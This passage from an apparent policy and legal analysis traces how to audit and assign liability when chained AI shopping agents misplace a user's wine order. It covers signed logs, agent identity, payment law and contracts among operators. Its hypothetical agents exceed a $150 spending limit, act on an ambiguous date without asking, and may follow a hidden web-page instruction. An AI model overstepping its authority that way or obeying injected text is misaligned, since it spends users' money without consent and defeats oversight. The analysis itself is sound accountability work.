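B's operator might still rewrite its log after Dana complains. The usual protection is to include each entry's hash in the next entry. But whoever controls the log can recompute all the later hashes after changing an entry, so someone outside the company has to hold a recent hash. B's operator could send its latest hash to A's and C's operators every evening without revealing anything about its other customers.

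### From the shop's receipt to Dana

Suppose everyone kept such records and the wine is waiting for the wrong Saturday. An investigator starts at the shop:

1. The shop's receipt contains the hash of the order that C signed. C's public key leads to C's operator.
2. C's record contains B's permission for ten bottles, at most $150, "next Saturday." B's signature on it leads to B's operator.
3. B's record contains A's instruction for "Saturday evening" and the $400 limit. A's signature leads to A's operator.
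4. A's record contains the $600 budget and the word "Saturday," which Dana approved on Thursday. A's operator knows whose account that is.

The investigator has now identified Dana, the three operators and the place where the wording changed. In the overcharge, the investigator would find the mistake sooner, because C's own record would show a $150 limit beside a $450 order.

If B's operator has deleted its log and C stored only the hash of B's permission, the investigator can't recover the text from the hash and can trace the purchase only as far as B's operator. Dana can start from A's record of hiring B for $400, but B may have arranged fifty dinners that Thursday, and nothing proves that this wine was bought for hers.

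*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a similar break in a much simpler purchase. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop, the agent's provider and the payment service all hold accurate records, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. Luitel proposes a *task reference*, a random label for one job that every participating company stores. If A's and C's records had the same label, the investigator could match them without B.

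The label itself grants no authority, and a dishonest C could copy one from another customer's dinner. Luitel therefore proposes that the provider sign a record tying the label to the user's account, the agent and the approved limits. In Dana's case, the provider is A's operator.

Each company should store the full signed messages it sends and receives, not just their hashes. If A keeps what it sent to B, and C keeps what it received from B, an investigator can see that B received "Saturday evening" and sent "next Saturday". The copies still don't show what else B read in between, such as a web page with a hidden instruction.

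### Who stands behind a key

Every step of that search works only if a public key can be traced to a company. Someone has to vouch for that connection, and there are three common ways to do it.

A *registry entry* is a line in a list that an authority keeps. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft of a US Senate bill, would create a registry for shopping agents and similar software at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. A registrar vouches for an entry only as far as it has checked it. The draft would let the FTC accept self-attestation, the provider's own declaration that it complies. The FTC or a certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. An entry could therefore be false for six months before anyone checked it, or become false later if the company closed or sold the agent.

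A *credential from a known body* is a signed statement that the company can show to anyone. The Legal Entity Identifier is a worldwide code for organizations, and GLEIF, the foundation behind it, supports a digital version that software can verify. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes adding Agent Mandate Credentials to show a shop which organization C belongs to and what authority C has. An outside issuer vouches for the organization, which answers for its agents. The statement can be false if the issuer was careless, a thief has the company's key, or an employee issued C's credential without permission. Even a true statement may be of little use, because a properly registered company may have no money.

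GLEIF expects agents to work in groups, often briefly, so their owners will have to issue and revoke credentials constantly. It warns that a scheme that requires a new outside check at each step may not keep up. An outside body could instead vouch for C's operator once and let the operator vouch for each agent. That seems workable, though GLEIF has an interest in wider use of its identifiers. Dana, as a private shopper, would need a different credential, such as one from her bank.

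A *decentralized identifier* is a name that its holder generates from a key pair, without asking any authority. It points to a document, often on a blockchain, that contains the public key. Anyone can check that the holder controls the matching private key, but nobody vouches for who the holder is. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) adds a signed ownership credential that names a responsible human and a delegation certificate that limits what the agent may do and for how long.

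The ownership claim is only as reliable as its issuer. If the "owner" is another identifier that someone has just created, the trail leads only to another anonymous key. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identifiers at almost no cost.

They also point out that an operator can keep a trusted identifier and secretly replace the AI model behind it. They propose storing a hash of the model and comparing its behaviour with what the operator declared. In their example, an agent that should respond in under 200 milliseconds takes 220. That is weak evidence of a swap, because a busy server could cause the same delay. An attacker could also avoid the delay by choosing an equally fast model. For Dana, a swap matters less than the owner's name, because C's operator ran the agent whichever model it used.

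The wine shop would do best with a credential from a body that checks companies. A registry would be nearly as good if the registrar verified entries before publishing them. The shop could use a decentralized identifier to recognize an agent that has bought before, but not to find out whom to sue.

### What a genuine record leaves open

A valid signature with an outside timestamp proves which key signed a text and that the text existed by a certain time, but not who used the key. As Wagman argues about mandates, it also can't show that an agent understood its instructions. Even with every record intact, Dana could prove only that B wrote "next Saturday" and that C booked the later date, not how C's model interpreted the phrase. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Desai and Riedl for AI that explains its behavior so that users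 can find and correct mistakes. It would be useful evidence if C had stored its plan before ordering, including the full collection date. An explanation that C wrote after the complaint would be much weaker, because it is only another output from the same model.

The records show that B introduced an ambiguous phrase and that C acted without asking. Whether B's operator, C's operator or both should pay for the loss depends on rules for sharing losses, which are not in any log.

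### Checking AP2's documents in a dispute

AP2, Google's payment protocol, has a fixed procedure for testing mandates and receipts when somebody disputes a purchase. It has five checks:

1. Verify the checkout mandate again under the rules the shop should have applied, including the limits on items and quantity.
2. Compute the hash of the shop's signed cart afresh from the cart itself.
3. Confirm that the checkout receipt refers to the hash of the closed checkout mandate.
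4. Verify the payment mandate, using the cart hash from the checkout mandate, so that both concern the same cart.
5. Confirm that the payment receipt refers to the hash of the closed payment mandate.

If all five checks succeed, the documents can serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw. If a shop sold 30 bottles under a mandate for ten, the first check would fail. The order for the wrong Saturday would pass all five if the mandate contained no collection date.

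Somebody also has to collect the documents. The shopping agent or the shop can supply the checkout mandate and its receipt. The payment documents can come from the shopping agent, the credential provider, the card network or the processor. A bank acting as Dana's credential provider may therefore hold only the payment documents, which don't list any bottles. It would have to ask for the checkout documents from the shop or the shopping agent's operator, either of which may be at fault.

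AP2's specification says that automatic retrieval of the checkout mandate would be very useful and suggests requesting it with the transaction number in the payment mandate, but version 0.2 doesn't define how. It also doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the documents, so a shop could delete its copies after 30 days, before Dana complains on day 40. Because this version doesn't cover delegation between shopping agents, the documents lead from the shop to one agent and its user, and wouldn't show that B had hired C.

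### Public rules and proposals

The AI AGENT Act comes closest to Dana's case. Senator Mark Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

The bill would require agents to keep auditable records in real time, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The June draft would also have required agents to show those records to the user on request. It would have barred an agent from passing a user's authority to another company's agent without the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization." The second agent would have owed the user the same duties. Under that rule, a clause in A's terms that A "may use specialist partners" would probably not allow A to hire B, let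 alone B to hire C.

These rules leave three gaps for Dana. The June draft covered only platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, so an independent wine shop would fall outside it. The draft also exempted records that the user had told the agent to delete. A dishonest user could order 30 bottles, have the instruction deleted and deny having given it, unless other companies had copies. Finally, Luitel notes that the bill as introduced doesn't expressly require records to connect across companies. A's operator, the shop and the bank could all comply and still be unable to match their logs.

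The bill would leave the technical standards to NIST, which announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. In a concept paper that month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent, and how to tie those actions back to a human's authorization. Comments closed on April 2, and Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses.

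The proposed project covers agents inside organizations, where one company can see and control most of what happens. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, which is what C is to the wine shop. Later work could cover public-facing and individual agents.

By mid-November, NIST's cybersecurity center had released a summary of the comments but not yet a draft project description, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence). NIST's guidance won't bind anyone directly, but the law firm Pillsbury observes that it often influences what supervisors and government buyers expect. Federal agencies could also benefit from guidance. In August an official, Doug Cossa, said they had no unified system for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

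Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Srinivasan calls it the first government framework specifically for agentic AI. Under the framework, as GLEIF quotes it, existing principles such as transparency and accountability still apply but need to be put into practice for agents, with meaningful human oversight throughout an agent's life. The framework is guidance, so it gives Dana no right to see B's log.

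The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit. Under Article 12, these systems must record events automatically. Their providers and the companies that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that buys wine is not on the high-risk list, so the delay hardly affects a purchase like Dana's. Srinivasan also sees a structural problem in the Act, which assigns duties to providers and deployers even though none of them may see the whole chain when an agent picks another company's tool during a task.

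Srinivasan's proposals would fill most of these gaps. Besides the log at every handoff, she wants a standard, verifiable identity that ties each agent to its developer, because a log is useless if nobody can tell whose agent it describes. She notes that the OpenTelemetry project has already published common formats for tracing agents' actions, but thinks the law still needs to require the use of such tools. In Dana's case, the identity should also name C's operator, since that company deployed the agent.

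### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Detailed logs would contain a lot of personal information about Dana and her guests. D's record might list who has a nut allergy, and a year of A's records would show where Dana shops and when she is home. Even a random task reference lets companies link their files, so Luitel would make it short-lived and visible only to those working on the task.

*Selective disclosure*, which AP2 already uses to hide the names of other shops, reduces what each company sees. B would reveal only the fields the other party needs and replace the rest with hashes. The wine shop could verify the collection date without seeing the guest list. This doesn't limit what B keeps, so the companies also need a retention limit. They could delete the contents once the time for disputes and lawsuits has passed.

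B's operator may also object that its log reveals which suppliers it uses, what it pays them and how it instructs its software. The concern is fair because C's operator would want to know what B pays other wine agents. A sealed record would largely address it. B's operator encrypts the record, leaves a copy with an outside custodian and gives its neighbours only the hash. In a dispute, an arbitrator or court orders the operator to open the relevant fields, and the hash shows whether anyone has changed them.

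The decryption key is the weak point, because an operator at fault would benefit from losing it. The custodian could hold a second key that works only with the arbitrator's approval. A court could also count a missing record against the company that should have kept it, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence.

The Technology Policy Institute (2026) warns that the cost of complying with security standards falls harder on smaller firms. If a record takes up five kilobytes, a million of them take up five gigabytes, which costs well under a dollar a month to store. Connecting to other companies' systems, managing keys and answering requests for records cost far more, and a two-person wine agency has nobody to spare for them. A shared service could do much of this work, though it would hold many companies' records in one place. For purchases of a few cents, recording a daily total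 for each customer would usually be enough.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody will read these records. Dana won't study four signed logs for a $150 order. Luitel suggests sending the user a short receipt in plain language. Dana's could say "C ordered ten bottles for $150," followed by the full collection date. If it arrived before the dinner, it would help her more than the logs would.

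Nobody has to read the logs until something goes wrong, but the companies need to know before then that B's operator is keeping them. They could pick a few completed orders each month and try to trace each one from the shop's receipt back to the customer. They would then find any gap in the records while the people who can fix it still remember the order.

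## Who bears the loss under payment law

Tracing the order back to B's operator would help Dana in a lawsuit, but few people sue over $450. She is more likely to ask her bank for a refund. In the United States, whether she gets one depends on how she paid. One federal law covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumer accounts, another covers credit cards, and state law covers business wires.

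The table applies these laws to the overcharge, in which C buys 30 bottles for $450, and to the order for the wrong Saturday, which stays within C's $150 limit. It assumes that Dana complains promptly, that A and B had the power to appoint the agents below them, that C's reading of "next Saturday" was reasonable, and that nobody has collected any wine.

| Way of paying | Who bears the $450 overcharge | Who bears the $150 for the wrong Saturday |
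|---|---|---|
| Debit card or bank transfer, if Dana legally "furnished" access to C | Dana, $450 | Dana, $150 |
| Debit card or bank transfer, if she didn't | Bank or shop, at least $400; Dana, at most $50 | Dana, $150 |
| Credit card, if C had apparent authority | Dana, $450 | Probably Dana, $150 |
| Credit card, if C had no authority to spend $450 | Card issuer or shop, $450 | Probably Dana, $150 |
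| Business wire, if the bank followed the agreed security procedure | The business, $450 | The business, $150 |
| Business wire, if the bank didn't | The bank, $450 | The business, $150 |

The amounts are the charges each party is left with, not counting the value of the wine. Dana can still collect the ten bottles a week late, but she has to buy wine for the party a second time. She bears that cost with almost any payment method, because these laws mostly concern whether she permitted the payment, and she did.

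### Debit cards and bank transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, limit what a consumer owes for an unauthorized transfer. The eCFR defines this as a transfer that someone else initiates "without actual authority" and from which the consumer gets no benefit. If a thief uses Dana's card, she owes at most $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of discovering it. After that, her share can rise to $500, which is more than the whole overcharge. If nothing was lost or stolen, she owes nothing as long as she reports the charge within 60 days of the bank sending her statement. In a lawsuit, the bank has to prove that she authorized the transfer.

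The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer *furnished* the access device, until she tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. The CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account. A card number stored with A probably counts as an access device.

The exception applies even when the helper exceeds the authority the consumer gave them. Under an official interpretation, the consumer is fully liable if, for example, the helper is a family member or coworker who does this. *Reg E and Unauthorized EFT Claims*, from the debit card network SHAZAM, describes someone who offers to fetch a missing ingredient for a dinner and adds a few things for themselves. The cook has to pay for those too, and can only try to get the money back from the helper.

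If A had ordered the 30 bottles itself, its operator would be in the helper's position, and Dana would owe the full $450. Her private limits would make no difference to the bank. Telling A on Friday that the dinner is off would not be enough either, because only notice to the bank ends the exception.

The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* treats this part of the law as largely settled. Customers who share their login or card details with a person or program bear the cost of the resulting payments until they tell the bank to stop, unless the bank broke its own security procedures. This is a fair account of A's position, but C's is much less certain.

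### Whether Dana furnished access to C

Dana gave her card details to A, which passed them to B, which passed them to C. A bank would argue for a broad reading of the exception, under which Dana furnished access to A's operator and that operator exceeded its authority in everything that followed. It would point out that she chose A and could have stopped all the payments with one call, while the bank had never heard of B or C and had no way to supervise them. If A's terms disclosed that partner companies might use her card, the bank could also argue that she furnished the card to those companies through A.

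Dana would argue for a narrow reading. The exception covers someone "who was furnished the access device" by the consumer, but C's operator got it from B's operator. Under the definitions on Lexaris, a "person" can be a corporation, so C's operator is a separate person, not part of A's. On this reading the exception doesn't apply, and since C had no actual authority to spend more than $150, the $450 charge was unauthorized.

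The rule on notice supports Dana. She can end the exception by telling the bank that "that person" may no longer make transfers. This assumes that she knows who the person is, but nobody has told her that C exists. Likewise, if the cook's helper lent the card to a neighbor, who bought a television with it, few people would say that the cook gave the neighbor the card.

The narrow reading fits the words better, at least if Dana never agreed that A could share her card. If she accepted a clear term allowing it, the broad reading becomes much more plausible. The bank has a practical advantage either way, because it decides her claim first and she has to challenge the decision. According to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, lawyers expect purchases by agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

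Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue* mentions a further doubt about whether an AI agent counts as a "person" under the exception. If A is only software, Dana can't have furnished her card to a person, so the exception wouldn't apply. But she could still lose protection, because an unauthorized transfer also requires a *person* other than the consumer to initiate it, and a court could find that Dana initiated the transfer herself, using A as a tool. Treating the operators as the persons avoids this problem.

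### Banks' new terms

In October 2026, several large American banks restricted outside agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't let them log in or make transactions on its digital banking platforms. Bank of America is limiting their access while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorizes, and JPMorgan Chase is blocking them until its own protective tools are ready. Banks have nevertheless found unvetted agents operating inside accounts, often because customers had given them a username and password, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

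Wikitree's *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026) reports that Citi changed its online terms in November to treat everything an agent does with a customer's login as authorized by the customer. This includes actions by other people or agents who obtain the login, even through a leak, so the terms would cover a chain like Dana's. Citi also says it has no duty to check whether an agent's actions match the customer's instructions. Wells Fargo's terms, in force since November 24, treat transactions by a customer's agent as authorized even if the customer didn't want or intend them.

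These clauses would turn the broad reading of "furnished" into a contract term. They may not achieve much, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act prohibits agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it. Citi can't use a contract to authorize a transfer by C that the Act treats as unauthorized, and it doesn't need the clause if the exception already covers C. Citi's terms also make an exception where applicable law provides otherwise. According to Wikitree, no court or regulator appears to have tested a clause like this. Such clauses may mainly discourage customers from making claims.

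The banks have good reasons for caution, since they can't see what a customer told an agent and a stolen login can empty an account. They also have commercial reasons. Albu cites an estimate that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo would pay $47 billion more a year if they had to offer 3% on deposits that now earn nothing, and agents could easily move such money elsewhere. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) points out that Citi's own agents don't expose customers to the added liability. A customer could therefore bear more risk by giving the same instruction to a competitor's agent than to Citi's.

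Regulators have said little in public about who should pay. Albu reports that they privately welcomed the restrictions, and that officials think the law may need to be clearer about how customers authorize autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong. In June 2026, Kaitlin Asrow, New York's acting superintendent of financial services, said her department wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as AI spreads (Pizzolato, 2026, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*). In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies had left agentic AI out of their guidance that year, while state attorneys general urged Congress to address it. By December, regulators were reportedly examining whether banks' liability policies on agents were unfair to customers (PYMNTS, 2026,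 *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies*).

### Credit cards

Credit card users have different protections under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines unauthorized use as use by someone who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and that doesn't benefit the cardholder. State law determines whether the person had that authority, so Dana's bank must ask much the same questions as the wine shop's lawyer. An official comment again makes the cardholder liable when someone she gave the card to exceeds their authority, until she notifies the issuer.

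Apparent authority can count against Dana here, but the shop's evidence of it is as weak as it would be in a contract dispute. If C had no authority of any kind to spend $450, the usual limit on her liability is $50. She would probably not owe even that, because under another comment an issuer can't hold the cardholder liable when someone without authority orders over the internet using only the card number and other details printed on the card.

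Dana should leave the 30 bottles at the shop. If she collects them and serves them to her guests, she has received a benefit, so the charge no longer meets the definition of unauthorized use. She has probably also ratified the order.

An issuer that wants to hold her liable must investigate first. The CFPB suggests steps such as comparing the purchase with her usual shopping, checking where the goods went and asking what she knows about the person who used the card. The findings would be mixed for Dana, because the shop is near her home but she has never heard of C. In court, the issuer would have to prove either that the use was authorized or that it had met the conditions for holding her liable, such as telling her about the $50 limit in advance. Under the statute, as GovInfo reproduces it, a cardholder otherwise owes nothing for unauthorized use.

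If Dana pays by credit card, Regulation Z also lets her dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. The issuer must receive her written notice within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the charge. In the overcharge case, a signed mandate for ten bottles would be good evidence that 30 were not "as agreed". Regulation E gives her no equivalent right for debit card payments, because it covers errors in the transfer, not problems with the goods.

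The wrong Saturday is a harder case. The shop is ready to hand over exactly what C ordered, on the date C chose, so it has delivered as agreed. Dana could say she never accepted the wine because she never collected it. Goodwin warns merchants about this kind of argument, because a customer who merely dislikes an agent's choice has a reason to make it. An issuer might side with her, but it shouldn't if the shop did nothing wrong and the contract bound her.

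She can also raise against the issuer any claim she has against the shop, other than a claim in tort. The CFPB requires that she first try in good faith to settle the matter with the shop, that the purchase exceed $50, and that it generally have taken place in her own state or within 100 miles of her address. A local wine order would qualify. But she can use this right only up to the amount she still owes on the purchase, so she could lose it if A pays her card bill automatically. It also doesn't help with the wrong Saturday, because she has no claim against the shop.

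### Business wires

Suppose Dana runs an events company whose software pays for the wine by wire from a business account. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs this payment, not the consumer rules. All 50 states and the District of Columbia have adopted Article 4A in nearly identical form.

Article 4A lets a bank and its customer agree on a *security procedure*, such as a signing key combined with a confirmation code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith when accepting a payment order, the order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. Whether a procedure is reasonable depends partly on the customer's size, its usual payments and the alternatives the bank offered.

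In the overcharge, C's software sends a payment order for $450 with a valid key, and the bank follows the procedure. The company bears the loss unless it can prove that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with payments nor from anyone who got access through a source it controlled. It could hardly prove that if it let its agents pass the key down the chain.

The bank also has to follow a written agreement or instruction that restricts which orders it may accept. The company should therefore give its $150 limit to the bank as well as the agents. If the bank then sent $450, it couldn't rely on the security procedure and would have to refund an unauthorized payment with interest. Wire transfers are rarely used to buy wine, but the same rule would apply if an agent bought $450,000 of kitchen equipment.

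### Europe and the United Kingdom

Dana would be better protected against the overcharge under the EU's second Payment Services Directive. Under the directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, and there is no general exception for people to whom she gave access. If Dana denies consenting, her bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A record that somebody used her card doesn't necessarily prove that she consented.

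She bears at most €50 of an unauthorized payment. She owes nothing if the bank didn't require strong customer authentication (two independent proofs of identity), unless she acted fraudulently. The €50 limit doesn't apply if she was grossly negligent with her security codes, and a bank would probably argue that giving them to A counts as gross negligence.

Even an authorized payment may be refundable. Under Article 76, a payer has eight weeks to request a refund of a payment made through the seller if she approved it without an exact amount and it came to more than she could reasonably have expected. Someone who approved an open-ended wine purchase for twelve guests could reasonably argue that $450 was unexpected.

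The directive also has a rule for payments made through a single intermediary. If a licensed company initiates an unauthorized payment from a customer's bank account, the bank refunds the customer first and then claims from the company if the company was at fault, so the customer doesn't have to find out who made the mistake. This rule would fit a chain of agents well, but it covers licensed payment firms, not every program that helps to place an order.

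British law follows the same structure, with a limit of £35 instead of €50. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, a credit card issuer also shares liability for a seller's breach of contract when an item costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000, so ten separately priced bottles of ordinary red wine wouldn't qualify. British banks must also reimburse many scam victims who paid by bank transfer, up to £85,000, but this doesn't cover an honest sale with the wrong collection date.

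Payment law would do little about the wrong Saturday in the EU or the UK, but consumer law would probably help. Shoppers there can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of receiving the goods, whatever the shop's refund policy. If C's order counts as Dana's own online purchase, she could return the wine and lose at most the cost of sending it back.

The EU is replacing the payment directive with a Payment Services Regulation. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. Among other changes, it would require banks to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. The new rules apply only after a transition period, so the directive still governs a card payment in December 2026.

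### Chargebacks and the networks' rules for agents

Card networks have their own dispute procedure, which determines whether the bank or the shop bears the loss. If Dana disputes the $450, her issuer can start a *chargeback*, sending the charge back through the network to the shop's bank, which takes the money from the shop. The shop can contest it with evidence, such as a signed mandate or a record that someone showed ID and collected the wine.

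The shop usually bears the loss for an online order that the cardholder denies making, but the issuer usually bears it if it authenticated the purchase through 3-D Secure. The networks also promise cardholders that they will owe nothing for unauthorized transactions, which is more protection than federal law requires. But that promise is of little use to Dana if her bank classifies C's order as authorized.

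Goodwin expects merchants to suffer most from disputes about agents' purchases. Processors can penalize or drop a shop with too many chargebacks. A large retailer can use a contract to make the agent's operator accept the risk, but a small wine shop probably can't. Goodwin advises merchants to make sure the customer sees the refund policy before the agent completes the purchase.

Visa and Mastercard have also issued rules or guidance for purchases by agents. According to Goodwin, Visa requires a company that lets users buy through AI agents to do the following:

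- register with the network;
- verify and authenticate the user's instruction;
- enforce controls that match what the user delegated;
- keep records, including the details of each transaction.

If A's operator had followed these rules, C's $450 order would have been much harder to place. Compliance should also protect the operator from network fines. But it doesn't settle a claim by Dana, because the rules are a contract among the network, the banks and the companies that use it, and she never agreed to give up her rights. An operator could authenticate her, enforce the $600 budget, keep perfect records and still buy wine for the wrong day. She could then sue for breach of contract, and those same records would be evidence in her case.

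### When the platform's agent misreads the user

Goodwin considers a dispute between the user and the platform (the company that provides the agent) to be the main legal risk. Payment statutes determine whether the bank must refund Dana, but not whether A's operator must compensate her after the bank refuses. General contract and agency law govern that claim, and the result depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

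In Goodwin's example, an agent books a ticket that meets every requirement the user specified, but the passenger has only an hour between flights to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user could argue that a ticket is authorized only if it can be used. The platform could reply that it offered a menu of preferences and the user never set a minimum connection time.

The user has the better argument. Every passenger wants enough time to catch the second flight, and a platform that sells travel knows far more about connection times than most passengers do. A connection that is merely unpleasant, such as a six-hour wait at night, is different because some travelers accept it to save money, so someone who won't should say so. The platform should have to meet, without instructions, any condition that nearly every user would have insisted on if the agent had asked. Users should have to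 state their personal preferences.

Dana's case against A's operator is stronger than the passenger's because she did name the day: she said "Saturday" on a Thursday, while arranging a dinner. The agents misread her instruction, whereas the flight agent failed to fill a gap in the passenger's. The operator could argue that she should have given a calendar date, and a court might reduce her compensation for that. But A could easily have asked her for the date, and could have shown her the collection slot before anyone placed a nonrefundable order.

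Her loss is also more than the price on the receipt. If she buys ten replacement bottles for $180 because she is in a hurry, she has spent $330 on wine and has ten bottles left over. A court would probably give her credit for the bottles she can still use. The operator's terms may also cap its liability or require arbitration, so a valid claim could still be worth very little.

Goodwin considers two ways for platforms to avoid such disputes. A platform could treat a purchase as authorized once the most important conditions, such as refundability, are met, or it could ask the user to approve the terms before each purchase. Asking every time is safer but makes the product less attractive. Goodwin recommends a middle course, with the agent pausing before higher-risk transactions, such as those with unusual merchants or atypical amounts. The agent should also pause before nonrefundable orders.

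### Whether AI providers should pay

At the November 2026 annual conference of The Clearing House, which runs payment systems for American banks, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions*, 2026). Banks have instead been moving to leave those losses with the customer, as Citi's terms do.

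Good reasons support the attorney's position. The provider, unlike Dana, can test its software, fix it, and spread the cost of rare mistakes over millions of purchases. If customers pay for the mistakes, a provider has less reason to spend money preventing them.

Panelists also discussed how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated, since it may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. This is a problem for the attorney's rule because a dishonest customer could give a vague instruction, regret the purchase and claim that the agent had exceeded the instruction. Providers might respond by charging more or by asking for approval so often that the agent saves little time. It is also unclear who the "AI provider" is when one company trains the model and another runs the agent.

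A signed mandate resolves much of this objection for the overcharge, because anyone can compare the $450 charge with the $150 limit. It helps less with the wrong Saturday, because the parties would first have to agree on what the instruction meant. Mike Lozanoff, who heads merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, told Payments Dive that it isn't clear who must fix the problem when an agent buys something nobody asked for, and that the rules "are not fully formed yet".

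The panel also pointed out that a shopping task can give software access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires, so any mistake can be larger. Limiting that access could partly remedy the problem. If Dana's bank had issued a payment token that worked only at the wine shop and only up to $150, the overcharge would have failed, and nobody would have needed to decide whether she had furnished access to C.

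For losses that still occur, A's operator is the natural company to refund Dana first, because it is the only operator she has a contract with and it started the chain by hiring B. It can then try to recover the money from the other operators.

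## Dividing the loss among the companies that run the agents

Suppose A's operator has refunded Dana $300, the part of the overcharge above C's $150 limit, and wants to recover it from the operators of B and C. Reselling the twenty extra bottles would reduce the loss, but software companies rarely have a license to sell wine, so assume nobody gets anything for them.

C's operator is the obvious company to pay, since its agent had a $150 limit and placed a $450 order. Its lawyers would reply that A and B handed over a card number with no limit, when they could have supplied one capped at $150.

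### Recovering the money through contracts

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from researchers at Google DeepMind, makes each operator liable to the one that hired it, even if a subcontractor was at fault. A's operator has no contract with C's, so it claims the $300 from B's operator, which then claims it from C's.

This works only if each contract covers the whole loss. Suppose B's operator charged $20 to arrange the dinner, and its terms cap its liability at that fee. A's operator recovers $20 and loses $280. B's operator has then lost only $20, so it can normally claim no more than that from C's operator. The cap therefore also limits what C's operator pays, even though its agent ordered the thirty bottles and it didn't sign the contract containing the cap.

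Bankruptcy has a similar effect. If B's operator fails, A's operator has to share whatever is left with the other creditors. The liquidator may collect $300 from C's operator, but that money goes to all the creditors. If they receive ten cents on the dollar, A's operator gets $30 on its $300 claim.

An *indemnity*, a promise to cover a defined loss whoever is to blame, would avoid most arguments about fault. If every operator promised to repay "any charge above the limit our agent accepted", A's operator would only need to show that the limit was $150 and the charge was $450. The promise would have to be in standard terms that agents accept before taking work, because operators won't negotiate one for a single dinner.

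Operators may not want to make that promise. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) notes that AI providers may refuse risks they can't quantify because they can't anticipate how customers will use their agents. Following the economist Ronald Coase, Gabison and Xian argue that contracts are the best way to divide such risks, but that courts and legislators must first clarify who is liable when there is no contract. C's operator has little reason to promise an indemnity if it might otherwise owe nothing.

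Tomašev and colleagues propose backing the contracts with a stake, which C's operator would deposit in escrow before C started work. C's work would be accepted unless B's operator objected within a set period and deposited a matching amount. If software couldn't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents would decide it, and C's operator could lose its stake.

A $150 order would need a $300 stake to cover the overcharge, and a faulty agent might go above $450. An operator with 10,000 open orders would have $3 million tied up. A human panel could easily cost more than $300. Stakes seem more useful for agents that are new to the market, whose operators have no reputation to lose.

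### Recovering it without a contract

If B's operator has no money, A's operator may want to pursue C's operator directly. Its best route is probably to take over Dana's claim. C's operator owes Dana duties under section 3.15 of the *Restatement* if its appointment was valid. A company that pays a debt for which someone else is mainly responsible can sometimes take over the creditor's claim through *subrogation*. A court may refuse subrogation to a company that had no obligation to pay, so a refund made out of goodwill is risky. A's operator should have Dana transfer her claim in writing when it refunds her.

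Suing C's operator for negligence is harder. American courts generally don't let strangers sue each other over carelessness that costs only money, although the exceptions vary by state. The $300 is a *pure economic loss*, meaning it didn't result from injury or property damage. The rule would be an obstacle even if a human wine buyer had made the mistake.

A second obstacle arises only when agents choose one another while working. Srinivasan examines three doctrines that courts might use to connect one company to another's mistake and finds all three fit poorly.

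Under the component parts doctrine in product liability, the maker of a sound component generally isn't liable for a defective finished product unless it took a substantial part in integrating the component. The assembler is liable for the whole. This makes sense for a carmaker, which picks its brakes years before it sells the car and can test them. But B's software picked C for Dana's dinner on Thursday afternoon. A court would have to decide whether A's developer had "assembled" a product that included C, an agent that may not have existed when the developer finished A. B's developer is a better candidate for assembler, but it didn't choose C itself either.

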